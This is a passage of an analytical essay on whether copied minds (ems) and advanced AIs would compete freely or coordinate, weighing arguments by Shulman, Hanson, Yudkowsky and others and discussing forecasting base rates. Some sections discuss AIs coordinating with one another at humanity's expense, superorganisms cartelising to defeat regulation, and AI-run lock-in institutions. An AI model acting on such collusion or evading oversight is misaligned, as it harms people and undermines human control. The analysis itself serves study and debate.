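Shulman expected competition to continue between superorganisms and between countries. He imagined two powers that could each destroy the other by striking first, but the attacker would lose 90% of its population to retaliation. Individuals who cared about their survival would be horrified. A superorganism could use the spoils to replace its losses, so it might attack. A country that banned superorganisms might also fall behind and have to drop the ban.

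Shulman thought the same groups could end this competition by treaty. Suppose copies of one em run country A's government and copies of another run country B's. Each country admits inspection teams that include copies of both ems. The teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and every member sees the same sensor data and can raise the alarm independently. Their messages are short and public so that nobody can hide a code in them, and the teams are regularly reset to a saved state so that they cannot pass on military secrets. Adding more countries could eventually produce a singleton. Shulman expected superorganisms to want one because competition would otherwise force them to make risky changes to their own minds. But he feared that selection might already have given them values that humans would find alien.

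If a few superorganisms came to run most of the world, they might reach an agreement more easily than 200 governments would. In the earlier example of countries that permit copying, a credible threat could hold together an agreement of at most six members. But small groups that coordinate well can also obstruct larger ones. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of companies that form a cartel and use it to defeat regulation meant to control them. They add that an organisation of selfless members spread across many countries could survive action by any one government.

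Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that organisms and human organisations share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. A firm's staff, for example, are more loyal to the firm than citizens are to the world. He also argued that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. If copies of a mind adapt to different jobs, it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind, and the copy with the best average performance may be worse at each job than the copy that specialises in it. Evolution has already adapted human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

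Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains cheaply. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He concluded that Shulman had at most shown that em organisations would be somewhat larger than today's, not that one would cover the world.

His historical comparison is weaker for ems than for people, because no past organisation could reset its members or check their loyalty by testing identical copies. The objection about specialisation is harder to answer. Even if Shulman is right, wages would be low at first, because competition between superorganisms keeps copies near subsistence until the superorganisms agree to stop competing.

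### Advanced AIs as a single agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that published Shulman's paper, makes a broader claim about AI. Assadi quotes him as saying that sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent", even when someone tries to play them against each other.

The usual argument is that AIs could read one another's code and modify themselves to keep promises. Suppose two AIs each control a country's policy on em copying. Each contains the rule "forbid copying if the other's code contains this same rule, and otherwise permit it". Both AIs find the rule in the other's code and forbid copying, so they don't need a court to enforce an agreement. If one rewrote its rule to cheat, the other would see the change before acting, so the cheater would gain nothing.

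Assadi objects that future AIs may resemble today's machine learning systems, whose behaviour depends on enormous numbers of learned values that no programmer wrote. Such an AI might understand its own code no better than people understand their brains, although it might redesign itself to be more transparent. It would also have to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs, a version of the problem in the warhead contest. Hanson thinks it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system and so escape the checks of competition.

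Yudkowsky mainly worries that AIs would cooperate with one another at humanity's expense, and that humans could not join in because they cannot reason reliably about the AIs' code. Cooperating at humanity's expense might require less coordination than limiting copying. The European powers divided most of Africa among themselves while remaining rivals, because each gained from the arrangement. A limit on copying requires every member to give up growth, and it can fail if one member resumes copying.

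### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Past agreements have ended largely because people changed their minds or new people took over. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could prevent this. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and they claim it could run an institution that kept the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

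First, the institution would have to preserve its goals. A stored mind could answer questions that no one had considered when writing a constitution. Comparing digital copies can also correct errors. If each copy of a record independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. The institution could keep copies in many places, so that no local disaster destroyed them all.

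The AIs that pursue those goals must also stay committed to them. Learning might gradually change their values, so the institution could start a fresh copy with the original values and ask it to judge any hard decision. It could also have many AIs with different experiences vote. Voting removes random errors, but it fails if the same experience misleads all the AIs in the same way. In that case, the institution could avoid such experiences, at the extreme by halting philosophy or technical progress.

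The institution would also need to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and his co-authors assume that it dominates the world's economy and armed forces. It could then build enough loyal AIs to watch everyone else and prevent them from making weapons of mass destruction or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. Foreign invasion, rebellion by its own soldiers and the death of its leaders would no longer threaten it.

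The major limits on weapons between rivals lasted a median of 15 years, which corresponds to an annual risk of ending of about 4.5%. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, an agreement would need that risk to be much lower, below about 0.07%.

Finnveden and his co-authors describe these as claims about what is feasible and mostly leave aside whether it will happen. They are more confident that AIs could store information than that AIs would keep their values, and nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the goals its makers intend. The institution would also need the backing of most of the world's economic and military powers at the start. AI could therefore make an agreement permanent without making it easier to negotiate and, by Fearon's argument about patience, the prospect of permanence might even make negotiation harder.

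They do suggest one way new technology could help. Countries that disagree could design AIs to pursue a compromise and give them the power to enforce it, which would solve the commitment problem. The countries could also start with an arrangement that lasts a few decades and strengthen it gradually.

They also argue that if the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance that it has done so reaches one half after about 690 years. But that state could be one without coordination. One of their examples of lock-in is many independent groups setting out to colonise space in different directions, after which global coordination might be impossible forever.

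### Staying out of competitors' reach

A community that nobody can conquer could limit copying at home without any agreement. Assadi's historical example is hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean. Farmers could not reach these islands until navigation improved.

How long a defensive advantage protects a community depends on how much faster its rivals grow. Suppose a community and a rival start with equal resources, and the rival can conquer the community only once it has k times as much. If the rival's annual growth rate is higher by r, it reaches that threshold in ln(k)/r years.

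| Resources the attacker needs, relative to the defender | Rival grows 2% a year faster | Rival doubles monthly while the defender stands still |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | about 55 years | about 1.6 months |
| 100 times | about 230 years | about 6.6 months |
| 1,000,000 times | about 690 years | about 20 months |

A community that did not grow during an em era of 12 to 24 doublings would need defences that could hold off a rival 4,000 to 17 million times as rich. Nuclear weapons might be enough, because they threaten damage that even a much richer attacker would be unwilling to accept. They would no longer deter a rival that learned to block them.

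Some futurists expect space to favour defenders. One reason, given by Assadi, is that the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. Over shorter periods, space could put a community that stays at home in greater danger. Bostrom and Shulman point out that even within the Solar System, most resources lie beyond the Earth. They think rivals might race to grow and avoid a destructive early war, and that the winner could later coerce everyone else easily.

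Groups might plan to compete as hard as anyone until they were safe and only then live as they wished. They would have to give up a great deal of consumption for a very distant benefit, which Assadi doubts people would necessarily do. Competition might also have changed what they wanted by the time they reached safety.

### Agreements on AI in late 2026

Governments and companies have recently begun to make agreements about advanced AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. All six companies are American, and any that already had similar controls could comply without changing much.

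The United States and China had announced talks a few days earlier, after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments described an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The quoted passages contain no promise from either government to limit anything.

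On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was due to advance at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent also said the countries would go on competing, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

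The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed their first limits on long-range missiles nine years later, so a channel like this can come before real restraint. But it can also exist for years without leading to any, and nine years would be several times the length of Hanson's em era. The present agreements show that rivals will discuss a technology while racing to develop it. Neither government has made a promise that requires a real sacrifice, so the agreements don't yet show whether either would keep one.

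A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues examined how governments could verify international agreements that set rules for AI projects using thousands of advanced chips. It identified six largely independent methods, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If six fully independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one caught it.

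Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and they warn that monitoring on this scale needs safeguards against abuse. Ems would be harder to monitor than the large projects Baker and colleagues studied, because a cheater could spread copies across many small data centres and might need to stay hidden for only a few months.

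## Choosing the baseline and estimating its probability

Nobody knows yet whether new technology will do more for governments that want to limit em copying or for those that want to evade the limit. In the meantime, a forecaster has to assume something. People who call free competition the "default" may mean that it is the most probable case, that it is the easiest to analyse, or that it stands until somebody refutes it.

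### Three meanings of "default"

How easy a case is to analyse doesn't affect how often it occurs. Physics students start with blocks that slide without friction because the calculations are easy, although no real surface is frictionless. The air around a moving car is almost always turbulent, and turbulence is one of the hardest things to calculate.

A presumption depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Courts presume that defendants are innocent, even in countries where most people who come to trial are convicted, because jailing an innocent person seems worse than freeing a guilty one. Drug regulators presume that a new medicine is unsafe until the manufacturer shows that it is safe.

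Hanson has defended his assumption of light regulation as both simple and usual. Its simplicity is not evidence that light regulation is usual, because a model without restrictions would be just as easy to solve if governments had nearly always restricted valuable technologies.

The most probable scenario can still be unlikely. If one scenario has a 20% chance and eight others have 10% each, a forecaster who picks the most likely one will be wrong four times out of five. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes Hanson's own odds in *Book Review*, his 2016 review of *The Age of Em*. If his key assumptions hold, Hanson expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations. Without that condition, the figure is at least 10%. Someone could accept both numbers and still think global coordination is more likely than not.

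The right presumption can also differ between two people with the same evidence. An adviser helping workers prepare for competition from ems might presume that coordination will fail, because preparing needlessly would do less harm than being unprepared. A diplomat deciding whether to abandon treaty talks might presume that agreement is possible, because giving up too early would be worse than continuing talks that fail.

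### RCP8.5, a scenario that people read as a forecast

Climate scientists have argued for years about RCP8.5, a scenario whose label misled people. It is one of four pathways that researchers published around 2011 so that different climate models could use the same inputs. The number means that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre by 2100. The scenario combines fast population growth, slow technical progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy, which put it near the top of the range of no-policy projections at the time.

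Researchers developed RCP8.5 as a high-emissions scenario, but scientific and popular writing widely called it "business as usual" (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). In *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, Hausfather (2019) pointed out that this phrase suggests a likely outcome if society makes no concerted effort to cut emissions. In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. They argued that such high emissions would require about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, and that existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming rather than almost 5°C.

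Some of the replies were about politics. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won't happen, scientists say* reported the opposite worry, that unrealistic scenarios make targets such as those of the Paris Agreement look less achievable than they are. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought the change would not be very substantive.

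Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later in 2020, arguing that it matched the world's total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1%. When critics applied the same test to a newer set of scenarios, two with much lower emissions fitted better than the successor to RCP8.5. A match over 15 years is also weak evidence about 2100, because the scenarios differ most in later decades.

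Schmidt underrates the label, because people measure a policy's effect from the baseline. Holding warming to 2°C prevents 3°C of warming if the baseline is 5°C, but only 1°C if the baseline is 3°C. Likewise, a treaty limiting em copying looks more valuable to someone who assumes that governments would otherwise do nothing.

Hanson's baseline carries a similar risk, even though he has published his odds. It assumes very light regulation, which is near one end of the range of possible policies, as RCP8.5 was near the top of the range of emissions. If that assumption is wrong, the world will almost certainly have more regulation than he assumed.

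### Reasons to expect competition

No authority has ever governed the world, and the major arms limits between rivals lasted a median of 15 years. Anyone who expects this pattern to continue will predict competition.

Global coordination is also fragile if it requires every country to comply. Suppose that 200 countries could host ems and that each has a 99% chance of keeping to a limit for as long as it matters. If their choices are independent, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Raising each country's reliability to 99.9% raises that chance to only about 82%. Assuming independence probably makes these estimates too pessimistic, because governments imitate one another and tend to succeed or fail together.

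Economists also have good predictions of what happens when people do compete. In experiments that Vernon Smith began in the 1950s, small groups of students traded an imaginary good, each knowing only their own price limit for buying or selling. Prices soon settled close to the predicted level, where supply equals demand.

But such predictions depend on their conditions. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of a book by Bostrom, describes a forecast much like Hanson's. If cheap substitutes for human workers arrive rapidly in a world with little regulation and strong property rights, human wages fall to about the cost of the substitutes. Economic theory supports the link between these conditions and low wages, but forecasters cannot use it to predict whether governments will let the conditions arise. For example, a state strong enough to protect property everywhere might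 also be able to limit copying.

Caplan doubts that even property rights would hold. In his review of *The Age of Em* for Econlib, he supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, and concludes that the chance is about 40% per calendar year. That implies about a hundred em generations a year. Hanson's typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, so if a generation lasts 25 subjective years, there would be 40 generations per calendar year and a still high chance of about 18%.

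### Reasons to expect regulation

Today's competitive economies are heavily regulated. Governments in rich countries spend around two fifths of national income, and about one American worker in five holds an occupational licence or certificate.

Hanson forecast that the em economy would double every month. Caplan thought regulation as simple as zoning could prevent this. He expected Hanson to answer that ems would start in whichever country welcomed them most, but argued that even the most welcoming countries have plenty of regulatory hurdles, especially for technologies that threaten people in power. He would be amazed if ems doubled the world's growth rate, and in a shorter Econlib post he denied that the economy could ever double in a year.

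In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson quoted the zoning objection and answered that standard growth models can predict far faster growth once factories make substitutes for workers, and that growth rates have already jumped more than fiftyfold twice. Those jumps are some evidence that politics does not always stop growth. But Hanson did not explain why governments would fail to slow the next one, and rulers faced nothing as sudden in the earlier jumps.

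Caplan's objection weakens the growth forecast more than the wage forecast. If zoning limited the number of data centres, hardware would become scarce while ems remained easy to copy. Ems would then bid up the rent on hardware (h in the wage formula). Wages would rise too, but ems would pay the whole increase to data centre owners and stay near subsistence.

Slower growth would still make a treaty easier, because governments would have more time. If the em economy doubled every 7.5 years, about twice as fast as the present world economy, evaders with a 1% share of it would need about 50 years to reach a half share, even if no one else grew. At Hanson's pace they would need less than seven months. His assumption that coordination will fail therefore depends partly on his growth forecast.

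Alexander treated light regulation as a premise of the book and didn't argue that governments would stop the em economy. He feared the results would be worse than Hanson expects, with employers controlling the reward centres of their workers' minds. He did call it a "dangerous assumption" that more competition will lead people to the best institutions. He compared it with an engineer's forecast in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander judged only eight of that engineer's 28 predictions even somewhat correct.

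In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that Alexander accepted nearly all the claims within the book's main focus but disagreed about how likely and how valuable the world it describes would be. Neither discussed whether governments would regulate that world. Alexander had written elsewhere that humanity could not coordinate nearly well enough to protect its values from competition, so he probably did not object to the baseline's assumption of no global coordination.

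Hanson grouped the two critics in *Caplan Debate Status* because both thought competition tends towards terrible outcomes unless moral feelings or other contingent circumstances hold it back. Caplan expected the first ems to be slaves, since neither the public nor the law would regard them as human. Hanson objected that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either expect good treatment or have to be killed against their will.

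Caplan's two predictions are compatible. Governments might restrict em businesses that threaten powerful people and do nothing to protect ems. Such regulation would slow the em economy without raising em wages.

In late 2023, Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a broader case for expecting regulation. He argued that many stories about dangerous AI wrongly assume that society will ignore the danger until it is too late. That year President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain hosted an international summit and Congress held hearings, even though AI had so far had little effect on the economy. Barnett expected the rules to become stricter as AI grew more powerful. He estimated a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models.

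Some readers answered that this had not happened by default, because people worried about AI had worked hard to bring it about. Another pointed out that China had introduced rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, even though such worries had less influence there. The disagreement shows that "by default" can also mean "if nobody makes a special effort". If people are likely to campaign for regulation, a forecaster who wants the most probable case should include the campaign and its likely effects.

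Since then, governments have paid attention to AI, as Barnett predicted, but so far they have set few binding limits. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

Barnett has also argued, with Besiroglu and Erdil, that nobody can prevent automation. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) claims that AI agents able to replace workers entirely will inevitably appear because they will be so useful, and that people can only choose between hastening this and waiting for others to do it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. A rebuttal published by the Cosmos Institute calls their belief "more akin to faith than law" and points out that people have steered technology before.

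Barnett's two arguments can both be right, since governments may make a technology safer without stopping it. Safety tests for ems would not limit how many copies people made. His evidence therefore raises the chance of some regulation much more than the chance of the limit on copying that would keep em wages up.

A few powerful backers might be enough for such a limit. Suppose three countries controlled the world's supply of advanced chips, and each had a 90% chance of supporting the limit. The chance that all three would support it is 73%, compared with 13% for 200 countries that each had a 99% chance. The three could then refuse chips to anyone who broke the limit. But they would also have to follow it themselves, which the nuclear powers did not do when they restricted the spread of the bomb.

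### How the base rate depends on the cases chosen

To weigh these arguments, a forecaster could count how often similar attempts at coordination have succeeded, but the answer can vary widely depending on which attempts the forecaster treats as similar. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes an example from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever left it. A forecaster could have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. None of these classes is clearly correct, so the choice depends on the forecaster's judgement.

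The table gives several base rates that could inform a forecast about em copying.

| Reference class | What counts as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| States throughout history | Ruling the whole world | None |
| Environmental treaties where defecting was very profitable | A measurable effect on emissions | 0 of 2 |
| Major limits on weapons between rivals that have ended | Lasting at least 30 years | 2 of 6 |
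| Environmental treaties in force long enough to judge | A clear change in what countries did | 2 of 5 |
| Countries with policies on gene-edited embryos | A ban on starting a pregnancy | 75 of 96 |
| Guilds, monopolies and trade bans compared earlier | Lasting at least a century | 6 of 6 |

The rates run from zero to 100%. The six restrictions in the last row are famous partly because they lasted, so their rate is certainly too high. The two treaties where defecting was very profitable resemble a limit on copying more closely, but even if half of all such treaties worked, both would fail a quarter of the time.

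The estimate also depends on the period counted, so the fact that no world government has ever formed can support very different numbers. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the chance of something that has happened s times in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). His rule treats every possible rate as equally likely before the trials begin. Counting the roughly 50 centuries since the first empires gives a chance of 1/52, or about 2%, per century. But no early empire could have governed the world, and counting only the two centuries since the first railways gives 1/4, or 25%.

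The essay that quotes Tetlock argues that reference classes are useless for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because nothing like it has happened. Limits on em copying are a less extreme case, since governments have often restricted profitable activities, and those restrictions are evidence about rulers' incentives. But none of them involved workers who could copy themselves within hours, and the base rates cannot show how much difference that would make.

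### Assadi's lower bound

Assadi avoids choosing a single reference class by breaking the problem into parts. His premise is that an evolutionary future is hard to prevent if all three of his safeguards are absent. If so, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With the invented values 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the product is 0.336, or about 34%. Each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. For example, a world that has failed to form a global government may also be worse than average at making treaties, so using the overall chance of strong coordination could make the result too low.

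This is a lower bound because a world government or a treaty could prevent an evolutionary future but might not. A world government might, for example, allow unlimited copying. Assadi adds that the estimate should be lower if humanity might first go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI. A 10% chance of that would reduce the estimate from 34% to about 30%.

The formula is most useful for answering someone who dismisses the possibility. To bring the bound down to 5%, that person would have to put all three probabilities at about 37%, or be very confident about at least one of them. Assadi gives no estimates of his own because he wants to show how much confidence a dismissal requires.

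Assadi's premise is plausible but not certain. One exception is a world in which people come to want the same things, a possibility he discusses under coordination. He suggests this could happen if people disagree mostly about facts, which better evidence could settle, if careful inquiry can reveal moral truths as physics reveals truths about matter, or if people who reflect on their values in the same way reach the same conclusions. If everyone fully shared a goal, nobody would want to defect and no agreement would be needed. Similar national regulation can also limit a technology without an agreement, as it has with human cloning, though Assadi might count that as coordination.

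Competition may also be too weak or too brief to determine the outcome. Assadi explains that wealth and fast technical change protect many uncompetitive practices today. Competition also sometimes produces the outcome people would have chosen anyway, which doesn't count as an evolutionary future. If these exceptions have a combined chance of 30% when all three safeguards are absent, the bound falls from 34% to about 24%.

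A forecast of most ems' wages can omit the third factor. A strong defensive advantage would let some communities limit copying safely, but others could still copy without limit. The communities that did so would grow fastest, so most ems would soon live in them and earn near-subsistence wages. With the same invented numbers, the probability of this outcome is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, assuming that ems exist and that informal restrictions do not stop the copying.

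The formula also doesn't include a date. The chance that no world government exists when the first em arrives may be 95%, while the chance that none ever forms could be much lower.

### When coordination comes and goes

The following simple model is only meant to illustrate how much the date matters. In the model, the world either has global coordination or lacks it. In each century, coordination forms with probability p if it is absent and breaks down with probability q if it is present.

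Let x be the share of time that the world spends coordinated in the long run. Coordination must then form as often as it breaks down, so (1 − x)p = xq, which gives

x = p/(p + q)

The table shows the results when p is 5% and the world starts without coordination.

| Chance of breakdown per century | Share of time coordinated in the long run | Chance of being coordinated after ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
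| 99% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 40% |
| None | 100% eventually | 40% |

The 99% figure follows from a median life of 15 years. If global coordination were as fragile as limits on weapons between rivals, it would be rare even in the very long run. But it would eventually become normal if it almost never broke down, even if it rarely formed. With a 5% chance of forming each century and no breakdowns, the chance that it forms within ten centuries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

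Hanson can therefore assume competition in his em forecast and still think that a world government is likely eventually. According to Alexander, Hanson guesses that ems are about a century away. In this model, the chance that coordination exists after one century is p, or 5%, however durable coordination is once it forms.

The long-run share depends heavily on guesses. With q at 20%, the two estimates of p from Laplace's rule, 2% and 25%, give long-run shares of 9% and 56%. Both p and q would also change with technology. A government with surveillance that no rebel could evade might reduce q almost to zero, and colonies around distant stars might likewise reduce p almost to zero.

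The share of time can also mislead because one state may have more lasting effects than the other. With p at 5%, the world waits an average of 20 centuries before it first coordinates, and competition could change a great deal in that time. Assadi warns that it may change what the actors value. If they later get to choose their future freely, they will choose according to values that competition has given them.

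People who regret a change may still be unable to reverse it. Once farmers had multiplied, the land could not have fed them all as foragers, so no later government could simply have restored the old way of life. Ems would create the same problem. A world authority formed after a few years of free copying might govern trillions of ems, most of them descended from those most willing to be copied. To restore high wages for everyone, it would have to shrink that population or make the economy grow faster than the number of ems, and its own citizens might not want a limit on copying.

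Some changes would be easier to undo. A new authority could repeal laws, break up companies and tax the winners' gains. It might also restart saved copies of earlier minds whose values competition had not yet altered, if anyone had kept them and people still wanted them back. These two conditions would each become less likely the longer competition lasted.

### Publishing several scenarios with probabilities

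A forecaster can describe several scenarios that do not overlap, estimate the probability of each, and work out what would follow in each one, rather than present one baseline as the future. The table illustrates this for em wages with invented numbers.

| Scenario, if ems exist | Probability | Chance that most ems earn near-subsistence wages |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unlimited copying everywhere | 45% | 95% |
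| Limits in some countries only | 35% | 85% |
| An enforced worldwide limit | 20% | 10% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a total probability of about 75%. A reader who thinks a worldwide limit is twice as likely can change 20% to 40%, shrink the other two in proportion, and get about 58%. Limits in only some countries make little difference to the total, so a critic of the forecast would do better to argue about the worldwide limit.

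If a forecast leaves out probabilities, readers may assume their own. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them were. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that users would make their own guesses. People later treated RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, as "business as usual," which suggests that he was right.

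Numerical estimates can also mislead. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" and warns that people find a risk more credible when someone has quantified it. Its main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. Among the experts, a quarter gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

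The essay accepts such forecasts as an academic exercise but objects to basing public policy on them. It argues that it is hard to tell from past results whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of very rare events, because so few of them happen. This argument applies less to coordination, since most estimates of the probability that the world will coordinate are not tiny. The essay's other objections, about reference classes and the long wait to learn whether a forecast was right, apply in full.

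Forecasters can reduce these problems by publishing a range and the reasons for it. For example, "10–40%, depending on whether a few countries still control the supply of advanced chips" lets readers know what to watch. Forecasters can also add predictions that can be checked later, such as the chance that the United States and China will sign a binding limit on any AI capability by 2035. A bad record on such questions would be a reason to doubt a forecast for the next thousand years, though a good record would not prove it right.
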